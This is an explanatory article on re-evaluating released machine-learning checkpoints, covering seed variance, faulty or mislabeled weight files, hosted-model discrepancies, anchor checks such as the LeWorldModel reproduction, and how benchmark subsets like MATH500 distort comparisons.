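# Re-evaluating released model checkpoints on their original test sets: reproducibility, comparability and data splits

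## What it means to test a released model as it stands

A machine-learning model is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which a training procedure sets from examples. Researchers usually measure how well a model performs by running it on a benchmark, which is a collection of test items with known answers and a rule for scoring the model's answers. Many groups publish their trained parameters, so anyone with suitable hardware can download a model and score it again.

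For example, a team might have 1,000 photographs, each labeled "cat" or "dog", and want a model that labels new photographs correctly. The team divides the photographs into three parts, and this division is the dataset's split. The training set holds 700 photographs. The training procedure runs the model on them repeatedly and adjusts its parameters to make wrong labels less likely. The validation set holds 100, which the team uses to choose among versions of the model, for instance to decide when to stop training. The last 200 are the test set. The team should not use them until it has made every other choice, because a version picked for doing well on certain photographs will score better on those than on others. If the finished model labels 168 of the 200 correctly, its score, here accuracy, is 84%. A rival that labels 160 correctly scores 80%, which is 4 percentage points lower.

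The team then saves the parameters to a file. That file, together with any other stored values the model needs to run, is a checkpoint, and a released (or open-weight) model is one whose checkpoint anyone can download. Scoring a released checkpoint without further training is an as-is evaluation. If the checkpoint already has a published score, this is a re-evaluation. People re-evaluate models to check a published score, such as the 84%, or to score several models with the same procedure, which published comparisons often fail to do. *The novelty exposed* (Türkoğlu, 2026) found that 22 of 40 technical reports on open-weight language models copied some or all of their comparison scores from other reports.

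### Running the weights, fine-tuning them, or starting again

Running a published model's weights unchanged takes by far the least compute of anything one can do with it. *Published Unlearning Numbers Move Per Checkpoint* (2026) audited 263 released checkpoints, and one pass over 15 of them took 3,368 seconds on part of a single graphics processor (GPU). That is under four minutes per checkpoint, and the pass included a refitting step that a plain re-evaluation skips. A plain re-evaluation shows only how the released file scores on a particular set of test items under a particular procedure.

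Fine-tuning means training the released model further on new examples, say to tell lynxes from wolves. This produces a new checkpoint, whose score depends on the fine-tuning recipe as much as on the starting point. The score therefore measures how good a base the released model is for another task, given a certain amount of extra training.

A released model is easy to confuse with the one that was scored, because the released file is often only the base. Modern models commonly go through a long general stage, pre-training, and then a short fine-tuning stage on a specific task, and the published score belongs to the fine-tuned version. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) covers 34 papers that report scores on a benchmark of document images. Five of them release the classifier itself. For 26, reproducing the reported accuracy requires repeating the fine-tuning, and in most cases the pre-training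 too. Five of those 26 did publish a pre-trained model, which is useful for other purposes but not for checking the score.

Retraining from scratch repeats the whole recipe, and the computing time adds up quickly. For *The MultiBERTs* (2021), Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues retrained BERT, a widely used language model from Google, 25 times. Each pre-training run took about 1,728 hours on TPUs, Google's own training chips (16 chips for four and a half days). The fine-tuning experiments for each run took about 208 GPU-hours more, including a search over settings and five repetitions. BERT is very small by present standards. OLMoE, an open-weight language model in Türkoğlu's sample, needed 256 high-end GPUs for about ten days, or about 61,000 GPU-hours, for one run.

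Retraining a released model tests whether its recipe produces a comparable model again, which is a different question from how well the released model performs. It also changes the model being tested. *A Free Knob* (2026), a study of rain forecasting from radar images, leaves two well-known systems out of its main comparison even though their checkpoints are public. Both were trained on radar products and resolutions that differ from the benchmark's. Scoring them on the benchmark would have required retraining, so the study would have compared against its own re-implementations instead of the released models.

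### Repeatability, reproducibility, replicability

The terms for checking other people's results are used inconsistently. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large professional society in computing, awards badges to papers whose results other people have confirmed, and it took its definitions from the science of physical measurement. Repeatability, the uncontroversial term, means that the same team gets the same result again with the same setup. Under ACM's *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020), other people have *reproduced* a result if they obtain it with the authors' own materials, and *replicated* it if they obtain it with materials they developed independently. The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) similarly defines reproducibility as consistent results from the same data, code and conditions of analysis, and replicability as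 consistent results across studies that each gathered their own data on the same question.

In 2020, ACM swapped its definitions of "reproducibility" and "replicability" to agree with other fields. The swap left a mismatch on the page for the old scheme, *Artifact Review and Badging*, where the heading "different team, different experimental setup" now has a definition in which the second team uses the author's materials. Barba (2018), in *Terminologies for Reproducible Research*, traced much of the confusion over these terms to a 2009 workshop paper in machine learning. That paper reversed a usage dating from the early 1990s, when the geophysicist Jon Claerbout asked his students to leave their work in a state that others could rerun with one command. The reversal had some justification, because experimental scientists had long used "reproducibility" for agreement between different laboratories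 with different equipment, as Plesser (2018) noted in *Reproducibility vs. Replicability*. That is close to the opposite of Claerbout's meaning.

The swapped definitions of "replication" and "reproduction" persist in NLP research. *Verification, Reproduction and Replication of NLP Experiments* (Çöltekin, 2020) uses "replication" for running the same code on the same data and "reproduction" for varying the settings. *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance* (2025) still listed contradictory definitions. Readers can't assess a claim that depends on either word without knowing how its author defines it.

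Re-evaluating a released model with its authors' code and test set is an attempt at reproduction, as ACM and the National Academies now both define the term. It reproduces only the last stage of the work, because nobody repeats the training, and even that stage rarely runs under identical conditions. *AI-Assisted Computational Reproducibility on the FABRIC Testbed* (2026), which reran published code on other machines, places such work somewhere between reproduction and replication, and most re-evaluations belong there too.

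These definitions settle who reruns what. They leave open what the resulting number describes, and for a trained model there are two candidates.

### One file or a whole recipe

An artefact claim is about one particular checkpoint, for example that this file labels 84% of these 200 photographs correctly. A method claim is about the training method that produced the checkpoint, for example that training in this way gives models that reach about 84%. Sellam and colleagues drew this distinction for language models, using the terms "artifact" and "procedure".

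The two differ because training involves chance. The parameters usually start from random values and the examples arrive in a random order, and a number called the random seed controls both. Write $L(s)$ for the performance that the model from seed $s$ would show on an unlimited supply of test items. An artefact claim concerns $L(s)$ for a single $s$. A method claim concerns the average over all seeds,

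$$\theta = \mathbb{E}_{S}[L(S)],$$

which researchers estimate by training $n$ times and averaging the $n$ test scores. With $n = 1$, the estimate of $\theta$ and the estimate of $L(s)$ are the same number, and this is why it is so easy to slide from one claim to the other. The uncertainty is different, however. Read as an artefact claim, the number carries only the error that comes from having a limited set of test items. Read as a method claim, it also carries the variation between seeds, and a single run gives no information about that.

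Sellam and colleagues retrained BERT 25 times, then fine-tuned each new model and the original checkpoint on the same tasks. On most tasks, the original scored within the range of the retrained models. It beat all of them on QQP, a test of whether two questions mean the same thing, and scored below all of them on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test. Chance may explain part of this, as may small differences in the training setup, since Google's original training data was no longer available. Either way, taking the original checkpoint's QQP score as typical of BERT's training method would have been too optimistic.

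*ConvMemory v2* (Pan, 2026) is a clearer case because it documents the gap between the two claims in detail. ConvMemory is a search component for chatbots with a long memory. Given a question, it ranks passages from earlier conversations, and version 2 reorders version 1's top ten. The paper measures the ordering by mean reciprocal rank (MRR), which is the average over questions of a score that is 1 if the first correct passage is ranked first, 1/2 if it is second, 1/3 if it is third, and so on. On LoCoMo, a benchmark of long conversations, version 1 scores 0.5824 and version 2 scores 0.6560.

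That 0.6560 is an average over five training runs with five seeds, and Pan did not save the checkpoints from any of them. The downloadable file comes from a later run of the same recipe with one of those seeds, number 7, and Pan reports no separate score for it. The headline figure is therefore a claim about the method, and no existing file has a measured score of 0.6560. Pan acknowledges this in the paper. The download page, Purdy0228's *ConvMemory v2 Evidence Reranker*, lists the seed and the five-run average but no score for the file itself.

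Pan later trained five more models for another experiment. They averaged 0.6677, and Pan puts the standard deviation between runs at about 0.009. If somebody downloads the file and scores it, a result anywhere from roughly 0.64 to 0.67 would therefore be consistent with Pan's results. The seed also decides which conversations go into training and which into the test, so each of the five runs had its own test set. The fair test for the downloaded file is the 938 questions that belong to seed 7. Running it on all 4,955 questions to match the headline result would almost certainly include conversations the model was trained on.

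A re-evaluation usually starts with an anchor check, which means reproducing a checkpoint's published score before drawing new conclusions from it. That isn't possible here because the released checkpoint has no published score of its own. The claim about the method is reasonably well supported, since two sets of five runs both scored well above version 1, but nobody has made a claim about the released checkpoint itself.

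ConvMemory is not the only such case. *ChainCheck* (2026), a paper on judging whether evidence is sufficient to answer a question, released models from a separate training run and warns readers not to expect them to reproduce its results. By contrast, the weights published with *Numbat* (2026), a machine-learning software project, are the exact file that produced the reported score, and outsiders can regenerate the numbers with independent public software.

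### What the weights cannot show

Re-evaluating the correct checkpoint and matching its reported score exactly still leaves some questions unanswered, most obviously how much the score depends on the training seed. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned a model to reason in Greek three times, changing only the seed, and got scores of 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. The test was fixed and the models answered without any randomness, so the 7.7-point spread came from training. It was larger than every difference between recipes that they had been trying to explain. If they had released only the run that scored 68.7, a flawless re-evaluation would have reproduced that score and made the recipe look worse than it usually is.

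Çöltekin tested a program that analyses the grammar of sentences in many languages, and reproduced the published scores exactly using the original code, data split and seed. Ten new seeds gave scores that spread over 1.30 points on average and 7.89 at most, and for 21 of the 90 datasets the published score lay outside the range of all ten. An exact match is therefore good evidence that the authors reported their scores honestly, but no evidence that the scores are stable.

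Seed variation is sometimes smaller than the effect under study. In *ReScraper* (2026), which compares two ways of cleaning web text for pre-training, the worst of five runs on one version of the text beat the best of five on the other. But those were the smallest models in the paper, since pre-training is expensive, and whether the spread is the same at larger scale is unknown. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) found large variation across eight seeds in models about three times that size, even with the order of the training data held fixed.

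Testing the released weights also cannot show whether the training recipe would work again if someone else used it. Few people can know this, because only 4 of the 40 reports that Türkoğlu read state more than one training run, and none of the 26 from 2024 onward does. Türkoğlu also points to earlier experiments in which most proposed changes to the Transformer, the standard design for language models, brought no improvement when researchers tested them all in one shared implementation. Re-evaluating a model that contains such a change could confirm the model's score but would not show whether the change contributed to it.

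Pan compares version 2 with a larger off-the-shelf ranking model, which scores 0.6688 on LoCoMo, slightly higher than version 2. Version 2 was fine-tuned on LoCoMo conversations, and the larger model was not. Scoring both checkpoints again would show which is better now, but finding out how they would compare if the larger model had received the same fine-tuning would require more training.

Publication rules tend to blur the distinction between claims about a released model and claims about the method that produced it. Under the NeurIPS author checklist, reprinted in *On the Learnability of Model Reprogramming* (2026), a paper with a new model should offer either access to the model or a way to reproduce it. Access lets readers check claims about the model, and a reproducible recipe lets them check claims about the method. Because either one satisfies the rule, a paper can comply without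 giving readers a way to check its main claim.

The same model file can also get different scores depending on how it is evaluated. *DUEL* (Turok, Schiff and colleagues, 2026) re-evaluated released language models that fill in hidden words in varying order. It did no further training and changed only the method for computing the probability that a model assigns to a text. Earlier work had used an approximation that assumes a random filling order, while *DUEL* computed the exact value under the order the models follow. One model, LLaDA-8B, gained accuracy on all six multiple-choice benchmarks tested, by as much as 9.7 points. The paper's estimate of how much more computation such models need to match left-to-right ones fell from about 16 times to about 9.

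The weights were the same in both cases, and the scoring rule alone changed the result. Two papers may differ in their test items, split, input preparation, metric and software all at once, so it can be hard to tell which of these caused a difference in their scores.

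## How a re-evaluation is carried out, step by step

With so many parts of an evaluation free to differ, a re-evaluator has to settle them one at a time and recover the published score before changing anything. The order goes like this:

1. Identify the exact weights: the repository, the version of it, the file, and the numerical precision.
2. Get hold of the test items that the authors used.
3. Rebuild the input preparation, meaning everything the software does to a test item before the model receives it, from the authors' source code.
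4. Decide how far the result may fall from the published score, then run the anchor check.
5. Compare models, or vary a setting, only after the anchor check has passed.
6. Leave out any checkpoint that failed the check, or report the failure next to its score.

The weights come first because a wrong file spoils all the later work, and wrong files usually run without any error message.

### Which file, exactly

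Many released models are on Hugging Face, which keeps each model in a repository, a folder with a recorded history of changes. People replace files, add converted copies and fix mistakes, so a model's name alone doesn't identify its weights. A revision specifies one state of the repository, using either a label such as "step116000" or a commit id, a string that identifies a single change. A hash, usually SHA-256, is a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents, and in practice two different files never share one. On EleutherAI's page for the language model Pythia-2.8B, for example, commit 2a259cd records a bot adding a copy of the weights in a second file format, along with the new file's SHA-256.

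A released checkpoint can contain the wrong weights. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, released Pythia as a family of models of different sizes, each with 154 checkpoints saved during training, so that others could study how a model changes as it learns. Wang, Tang and Qi (2026), in *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics*, found that one Pythia-1B checkpoint, the revision labeled step116000, holds weights from a different training run. The weights at steps 115,000 and 117,000 nearly match, as expected for two points so close together in one run, but the weights in step116000 do not fit between them. That revision is also the only one for Pythia-1B produced by a different export process. The mistake dates from the first upload, so there is no earlier, correct copy.

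Wang and colleagues computed each measurement from several checkpoints in a row, so the one bad file spoiled their measurements at six consecutive points in training, plus some earlier ones that also used it. They masked all of these, listed them in a footnote, and left Pythia-1B out of every comparison across model sizes.

The Pythia-2.8B series had a different fault. The researchers behind *Lagged Coupling* (2026) hashed every checkpoint before using it and required all the hashes in a series to differ. In the standard Pythia-2.8B series they did not: files labeled as different training steps had identical contents. The files had plausible sizes and loaded normally, so neither of those checks would have caught it. Li (2026), in *Learning (to reproduce Pythia 2.8b) pretraining*, traced five generations of uploads and found corrupt files in the latest three. In the newest standard repository,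 two of the file formats contain the same weights at every step, and those are almost the finished weights of a sibling model, trained on a version of the data with repeated documents removed. The remaining format contains the sibling's weights at the matching step. So the loading software's choice of format decided which wrong model a user got. EleutherAI was repairing the files when Li wrote. (Li's own retraining experiments suggest that the sibling's label may be wrong too, and that it probably saw the data with the repeats left in. Li calls the evidence convincing but not conclusive.)

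Hashing catches duplicate files, but it would not have caught step116000, whose contents are unique. A hash can prove that a file is the right one only if the authors published the hash of the file they scored.

### Loading, conversion and precision

A correct checkpoint file can still produce the wrong model if software loads or converts it incorrectly. *Plumbline* (2026) describes a loader that swapped the rows and columns of certain matrices in gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The matrices are square, so shape checks did not detect the error. The model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, was 17.08 instead of 1.48. In *Reversible Foundations* (2026), a converted file had the right size but stored parameters under names that the new model didn't use. The loader skipped them, left the model's corresponding parameters at their random starting values, and reported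 success.

*Training on the Future* (2026), a study of forecasting models, reused the original authors' public code, which saves every checkpoint under the same file name, so training on a second dataset overwrote the model from the first. The researchers could not rebuild the lost weights exactly, so they discarded the whole batch of results and ran it again with separate folders.

A model's identity also includes its numerical precision. Computers store each parameter in a limited number of bits, and quantization shrinks a model by using fewer. *HindsightBench* (2026), which tests whether models use knowledge of later events in tasks set at an earlier date, ran the same weights of Qwen3.6-27B at three precisions. It took the 8-bit version as the reference and defined a stable result in advance. The 4-bit version passed, with a main effect of 17.2 points against the reference's 19.3. The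 16-bit version failed on that effect but passed on the two other measures. Since the number of bits alone did not predict which version would pass, a re-evaluation should report the precision and test any change to it.

### Hosted copies

Large models need expensive hardware, so many evaluators send their test items to a company that runs the model for them. These evaluators can't hash the checkpoint file and can identify the model only by its name. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) warns that a host may have quantized or fine-tuned the model, altered the prompts, changed the default settings or routed requests to a related variant without changing the name.

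The same model can score very differently on different hosts. In August 2025, Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models and the services that host them, tested gpt-oss-120b on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, 32 times on each of eleven hosts. Willison (2025) collected the results in *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers*. The median score was 93.3% on six hosts, 83.3% on Amazon, 80.0% on Microsoft's Azure, and 36.7% on the service of a company that sells compressed models.

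The test set the model's reasoning effort, which controls how long it reasons before answering, to "high". A Microsoft engineer confirmed that Azure was running an old version of vLLM, the software that served the model, which ignored this setting and always used "medium". OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports 92.5% on the same competition at high effort and 80.0% at medium effort. Azure's score almost exactly matched the medium score, so Azure was probably running the correct weights. By August 20 Azure had fixed the fault and scored 93.3%.

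Hosts still differed in 2026. Artificial Analysis (2026) now runs the official weights on its own machines as a reference and reports each host's accuracy as a percentage of that. According to its *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1 Methodology*, the figure combines 500 tool-use tasks, 250 very hard questions and 25 questions about long documents, most of them repeated several times. In autumn 2026 its page *gpt-oss-120b (High) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* listed fifteen hosts. Ten were between 97% and 104% of the reference, three were between 90% and 93%, Together AI was at 81% and Google Vertex was at 78%. A year earlier, Together AI had been among the top six and Amazon, now at 104%, had been near the bottom. The two rankings use different tests, so they aren't strictly comparable, but a host's good result one year is clearly little guarantee of a good result the next.

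Outright substitution seems rarer. In *Forty Questions*, Parikh (2026) identified models from their one-word answers to prompts such as "Name a smell", which works because each model has habitual odd choices. Of 96 hosted copies of 13 open models, 92 matched the advertised model. One copy listed as Llama 4 Maverick was Google's Gemma 4. Its replies identified it as Gemma 4, and its billed token counts matched Gemma 4's tokenizer. Another copy behaved like the advertised model with reasoning switched off, and the other two mismatches remained unexplained. For identical messages, hosts billed more input tokens for 19 of 95 copies than other hosts did for the same model, which suggests hidden text before the user's message or a different message format. Fifteen of those 19 still matched the advertised model, so a copy can pass an identity test and still receive different input from what the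 evaluator sent.

Moonshot AI, the developer of the Kimi models, reports in *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* that users kept sending it strange benchmark scores for its open weights, and that it traced a good share of them to wrong sampling settings. It now publishes a set of tests that hosts can run on their own deployments. Pinning the model file doesn't guarantee matching results. In vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, an engineer describes running one exact commit of Kimi K2 on a private server and at first falling far short of Moonshot's own service, which had made 1,286 tool calls without a formatting error.

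A score from a hosted copy therefore applies to one company's service at the time of testing. A re-evaluator who can't download the weights should at least report the host, the date and every setting, and run the anchor check on the same host.

### The test items and the input: LeWorldModel

*The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (Singh, August 2026), a reproduction of LeWorldModel, shows the remaining steps in detail, including mistakes. LeWorldModel, by Maes and colleagues, is a world model, a network that learns to predict what an agent will see next if it takes a certain action. A planner can use those predictions to choose actions. It tries 300 random action sequences inside the model, keeps the 30 that seem to end closest to the goal, generates new ones like them, and repeats. In TwoRoom, the simplest task in the LeWorldModel paper, a dot has to reach a goal in an arena of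 two rooms joined by a door. Maes and colleagues reported that LeWorldModel reached about 87% of its goals, while rival methods reached 97% to 100%. Singh set out to check this with one laptop and four rented training runs at about six dollars each.

Each test item is an episode with a starting position and a goal. The release included 10,000 recorded episodes but not the list used in the original test, so Singh drew fifty at random with a fixed seed and recorded this as a deviation. Singh also checked that the simulator matched the recordings. Rendering the recorded positions gave pixel-identical images, and replaying the recorded actions produced the same path.

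For three training runs, Singh tested models in a homemade 32-pixel version of the arena that looked almost the same as the original. In the model's encoding, pictures from this version were 25 times further from the training pictures than the training pictures were from each other, and every planning score from that period was worthless. Afterwards, Singh's harness measured this distance before each evaluation and printed no score if it was too large. Small mismatches in test items also need care. In *Training on the Future*, the authors' code produced 12,171 test windows on one dataset and the re-evaluators' code produced 12,170, so the researchers matched the windows by index and scored every method only on the windows present in both sets.

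Singh reimplemented the method instead of running the original scripts, then twice compared the new code with the released configuration files and concluded that they agreed. A later comparison of 40 elements with the source code found four conventions that must be followed for the model to work at all.

Two of them concern actions. LeWorldModel uses every fifth frame, and the dot takes five actions between those frames. The original data loader collects all five, while Singh's kept only one. In TwoRoom the dot moves in proportion to the sum of its actions, so Singh could calculate the resulting error. The movement implied by the single action was typically wrong by 25.6 units, while the typical movement was only 13.3. The part of the network that processes actions needs ten inputs, two for each of the five actions, and the original training script calculates that width when it starts. Singh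 counts this among the things that no configuration file records. The number ten does appear in a file released with the checkpoint, but a reader would still have to guess what the ten inputs are.

The other two concern scale. The paper's code shifts and rescales pixel values using the average colors of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, whereas Singh had only divided them by 255. It also removes the row with missing values at the end of each episode, then standardizes the actions by subtracting the dataset's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Switching from the paper's pixel scaling to Singh's alone raises the released checkpoint's error in predicting the next frame from 0.41 to 5.1 times the error of assuming that nothing moves.

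Singh argues that running the authors' scripts would have hidden all four conventions, because the scripts apply them silently. Singh is right, so rewriting the scripts is the better test of whether a release is complete. Someone who only wants the score is still better off starting from the authors' code, because there are fewer ways to make a mistake.

### The anchor check

Singh scored the authors' checkpoint before trusting any number from the retrained models, changing only the weights in the harness. The first result was 46.0%, which would have looked good without a published score to compare against. The run finished without errors, the picture check passed, and a control that took random actions scored the same as before. The pattern of failures revealed the error. When the planner succeeded, it did so unusually fast, and in 22 of its 27 failures the dot ended up further from the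 goal than it had started, as if the model underestimated how far each action moved it. Singh measured the scale of the actions directly, found it wrong and corrected it.

There was also a choice of procedure to make, because Maes and colleagues had published two. Their repository places the goal where the dot was 25 frames after the start of the recording and allows 50 steps to reach it. Their paper's appendix has 100 frames and 150 steps. Singh ran the checkpoint under both, and under five other readings of the description. These are four of the seven results:

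| How the goal is chosen | Steps allowed | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|
| Position 25 frames later (repository) | 50 | 42 of 50 (84.0%) |
| Position 100 frames later | 50 | 6 of 50 (12.0%) |
| Position 100 frames later (appendix) | 150 | 7 of 50 (14.0%) |
| Target stored with the episode | 150 | 4 of 50 (8.0%) |

Only the repository's settings give a success rate near 87%. Random actions reached 9 of the 50 goals (18%) under those settings, so the 84% doesn't indicate that the test is easy.

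The comparison between 84.0% and 8.0% is the cleanest, because both runs used the same fifty episodes, weights and planner. With the nearby goal, the checkpoint solved 39 episodes that it missed with the stored target, and missed only one that it had solved with the stored target. Singh describes the goal as the only thing that changed, but the step limit changed too. This can't explain the drop, because the 8.0% run was allowed three times as many steps.

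The appendix's settings also don't fit the released data. No recorded episode is longer than 101 frames, so a goal exactly 100 frames ahead is possible only in the 6,056 episodes that ran to that limit. The program that generated the recordings reached its target in only 91 of these, so the planner's goal would almost always be wherever the program was when it ran out of time. Singh found this in a minute by checking the episode lengths, after spending a day ruling out five other explanations. The appendix may instead mean that 100 frames is the maximum distance, but Singh did not test that reading.

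The tolerance has to be set before the scores are compared, since anyone who has already seen 84% next to 87% will find it easy to call that a match. Artificial Analysis considers a host at parity if its result falls inside the reference's 95% confidence interval, a range that allows for chance. Singh's test of 84% against 87% gave p = 0.53, meaning that chance alone would often produce a gap that size, and the interval around the 84% runs from 71.5% to 91.7%. The check can therefore easily distinguish the repository's settings from the appendix's, but it could not detect a harness fault that lowered the score by five points.

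Trying several procedures and keeping the one that matches risks an accidental match, and the risk grows with the number of attempts. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes this approach for public benchmarks. Its developers at Yandex first re-evaluate models with published results, then choose a procedure that roughly reproduces them. They investigate gaps in both directions, which is a useful safeguard because people tend to look for bugs when a score is too low and accept one that is too high. In Singh's case an accidental match is hard to believe, since the other six readings all gave between 8% and 14%.

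### What fifty episodes and one seed leave open

Once the anchor was in place, Singh compared the retrained model with the authors' checkpoint on the same episodes. The retrained model, with all four conventions corrected, reached 47 of the 50 goals (94.0%). The authors' checkpoint reached 42 (84.0%), all of which the retrained model also reached.

That looks decisive and isn't. The usual paired test considers only the episodes on which the two models differ, and asks how often a fair coin would give a split at least as lopsided. For five out of five, counting both directions, the probability is

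$$2 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^5 = 0.0625,$$

which misses the conventional threshold of 0.05. With only five disagreements, no result could have reached it. The planner is also touchy. In one of Singh's own checkpoints, recomputing some stored averages without altering any trained weight moved the prediction loss by less than 2%, and yet changed the outcome of seven of the fifty episodes.

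The comparison between the 94.0% and the published 87% is even weaker, because nobody outside the original team knows which episodes were used to compute the 87%. Singh also trained each configuration with only one seed, so the experiment can't show whether a higher score comes from a better recipe or a lucky run.

Another of Singh's experiments shows how much a result can depend on the checkpoint. Singh planned a test in advance, using 110 pairs of episodes matched for distance, to see whether the planner does worse when the goal is in the other room. On one checkpoint, the planner reached 79.1% of goals in the same room and 40.0% in the other, a gap of 39.1 points that would almost never arise by chance. After Singh corrected the scale of the actions, the gap shrank to 12.7 points. On the retrained checkpoint it was −6.4 points, which could easily be due to chance. The first result was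 real, but even with a careful design it applied only to one checkpoint run with one action scale.

### When the anchor check fails

A failed check shows that the published material, as the re-evaluator understood and ran it, doesn't give the published score, but the authors may still have reported their score correctly. If Singh had read only the appendix, the result would have been 14% against a reported 87%, and it would have been easy to conclude wrongly that the authors had inflated their score about sixfold.

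A re-evaluated score can differ from the published one for many reasons. In *Reproducing MT3 transcription results on Slakh2100*, Tan (2023) ran the released checkpoint of MT3, a Google model that turns recordings into musical notes, and compared three versions of its score with the published figures. The versions differ in how precisely the model must identify the instrument. The loosest gave 0.50, against a published 0.48, and the strictest gave 0.28, against a published 0.55.

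Ian Simon, one of MT3's authors, replied that the released model was not exactly the one they had scored, because the team's internal code differed slightly from the public version, though he didn't expect this to matter so much. He suspected the scoring code, which computes many variants of the score, some with drums and some without, and he couldn't remember which one the paper had used. Tan tried the version without drums and got 0.10. Simon then guessed that the instrument numbers in Tan's copy of the test data didn't match those the model produces. The thread ends there. The cause could be the released model, the metric, the labels or Tan's procedure, and none of these would mean that 0.55 was wrong when the team measured it.

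A re-evaluator first looks for their own mistakes. Singh reports that when an automatic check on a training run failed, the fault was more often in the check than in the run. Singh also wrote to the authors on July 31, 2026, with four questions, and had no answer by the time of submission. The released files settle three of them in practice. For example, the appendix gives the number of past frames the model looks at as one and the repository gives it as three, and the checkpoint contains a table with exactly three positions, which matches the repository. The files don't show which learning rate (the size of each training adjustment) produced the checkpoint, or which of the two test procedures the authors meant to publish. If the results match under the repository's settings, the authors probably used those settings, but only they can confirm it.

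If a model's low score is still unexplained after the obvious causes have been checked, it is reasonable to leave the model out of a comparison as long as readers are told. The Yandex team dropped DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base from one of its tables because the model scored close to zero under every setting they tried, and they stated this above the table. The same model scored well in their other tests, so the near-zero result may well come from the procedure. Reporting that score would have made Yandex's own model look better than the evidence supports, and omitting the model without explanation would have hidden a problem that somebody else might be able to solve.

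## Different test items under the same benchmark name

The same benchmark name can refer to different sets of test items. Maintainers correct labels, delete bad questions and keep some items secret, and evaluators use smaller subsets to save money. Two papers can therefore report different scores for the same checkpoint under the same benchmark name, even with bug-free software, only because their test items differ.

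### How one name comes to cover several test sets

When papers use different test items under the same benchmark name, often one of them has used a subset. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* describes an index of nine language model tests, including HLE-Diamond, a 1,000-question version of Humanity's Last Exam, and a "hard subset" of the science benchmark CritPt v2, which keeps 40 of its 70 problems. Artificial Analysis names each version separately and lists the originals too. If someone copies a score without the version name, a score on the 40 hard problems looks like a poor score on all 70.

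Evaluators who want a harder test may keep only the items that many models get wrong. This also selects items whose official answer is wrong, since good models are marked wrong on those too. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) measured the effect on ImageNet-V2, a set of 10,000 labeled photographs, with 36 models that had not been used for the filtering. They averaged 72% on the whole set, 23% on the images the filter kept, and 45% on the kept images whose labels also passed a check.

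Relabeling changes the answers to some test items without changing the items themselves. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) compared 34 pretrained models on ImageNet photographs whose labels human raters had corrected. The number of photographs ranged from 468 to 1,428, depending on how many of the five raters had to agree. The models' ranking on these photographs differed significantly from their ranking on the original test, and smaller models tended to beat larger ones. But ImageNet's usual test set has 50,000 photographs, so correcting even 1,428 labels can change a model's score on the full set by at most about 3 percentage points.

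The easiest way to spot a different test set is to count its items. If a model answers 500 questions once and each answer is marked right or wrong, its score must be a multiple of 0.2%. A reported score of 64.3% must therefore come from averaging several runs, giving partial credit, or using a different number of items.

### What the mix of items does to a score

Suppose a benchmark contains easy items and hard ones. Groups like these are called strata, and they can also be classes, languages or topics. If a model's accuracy on stratum $k$ is $a_k$, and that stratum makes up a share $w_k$ of the items, the overall accuracy is

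$$A = \sum_k w_k a_k.$$

A model that correctly answers 90% of easy items and 50% of hard ones scores 74% on a test with 60% easy items (0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 50). On a test with 40% easy items, it scores 66%. The 8-point difference is the change in the share of easy items (0.2) times the accuracy gap between easy and hard items (40 points).

Suppose another model gets 92% of easy items and 52% of hard ones, beating the first model on both. If its developers happened to use the harder mix, they would report 68%, and a reader comparing that with the first model's 74% would wrongly conclude that the first model is better.

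The comparison can be fixed if both papers report the accuracy and number of items for each stratum. Readers can then apply the same weights to both models. With 60% of the weight on easy items, the rival's score becomes 0.6 × 92 + 0.4 × 52 = 76%, which correctly puts it 2 points ahead. Someone with the item-by-item results can get the same score by weighting each easy item in the rival's test by 1.5 (0.6/0.4) and each hard item by two-thirds (0.4/0.6).

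Reweighting can't make up for a stratum that one test lacks, and accuracy on a stratum of 20 items is very noisy, because each item is worth 5 percentage points. It also corrects only for recorded features. Sometimes there is no single right set of weights. A third model with 80% on easy items and 62% on hard ones scores below the first model on the easier mix (72.8% against 74%) and above it on the harder one (69.2% against 66%). Which model is better depends on which mix is closer to the intended use.

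### MATH and MATH500

A 2025 dispute shows how quickly people lose track of which test items were used. MATH is a collection of competition mathematics problems, and MATH500 is a 500-problem subset. Researchers examined seven widely shared papers on reinforcement learning for language models, which rewards a model for good answers. Some of these papers reported gains even when the rewards were random. The researchers argued that most of the papers had understated how well the models did before this training, so better prompts and settings alone might produce the same gains. In several cases, they said, the trained model scored below a properly measured starting model.

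A reader then checked the starting score of Qwen2.5-Math, which "Spurious Rewards" gave as 49% and the critics gave as 64.3%. The reader pointed out that the Qwen team's own paper gives 55.4%, which made 49% look quite believable. The critics replied that 55.4% was a score on the full MATH set, whereas "Spurious Rewards" used MATH500. They had taken 64.3% from another paper because it also used MATH500, and the discussion turned up two more papers with similar scores.

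| Score before the extra training | Test items | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|
| 49% | MATH500 | "Spurious Rewards" |
| 55.4% | Full MATH | The Qwen team |
| 63.6%, 64.3%, 64.8% | MATH500 | Three other papers |

The critics were right that the 55.4% score is not evidence for the 49% score. But 49% and 64.3% are both MATH500 scores, so the original disagreement must come from something other than the choice of items, such as the prompt or the way the software reads answers. The choice of items may not fully explain the gap between 55.4% and 64.3% either. If MATH500 were a random sample of MATH, chance would rarely move the score by more than about 4 points, and this gap is 8.9 points. The Qwen team also put four worked examples in the prompt, so the procedures probably differed too.

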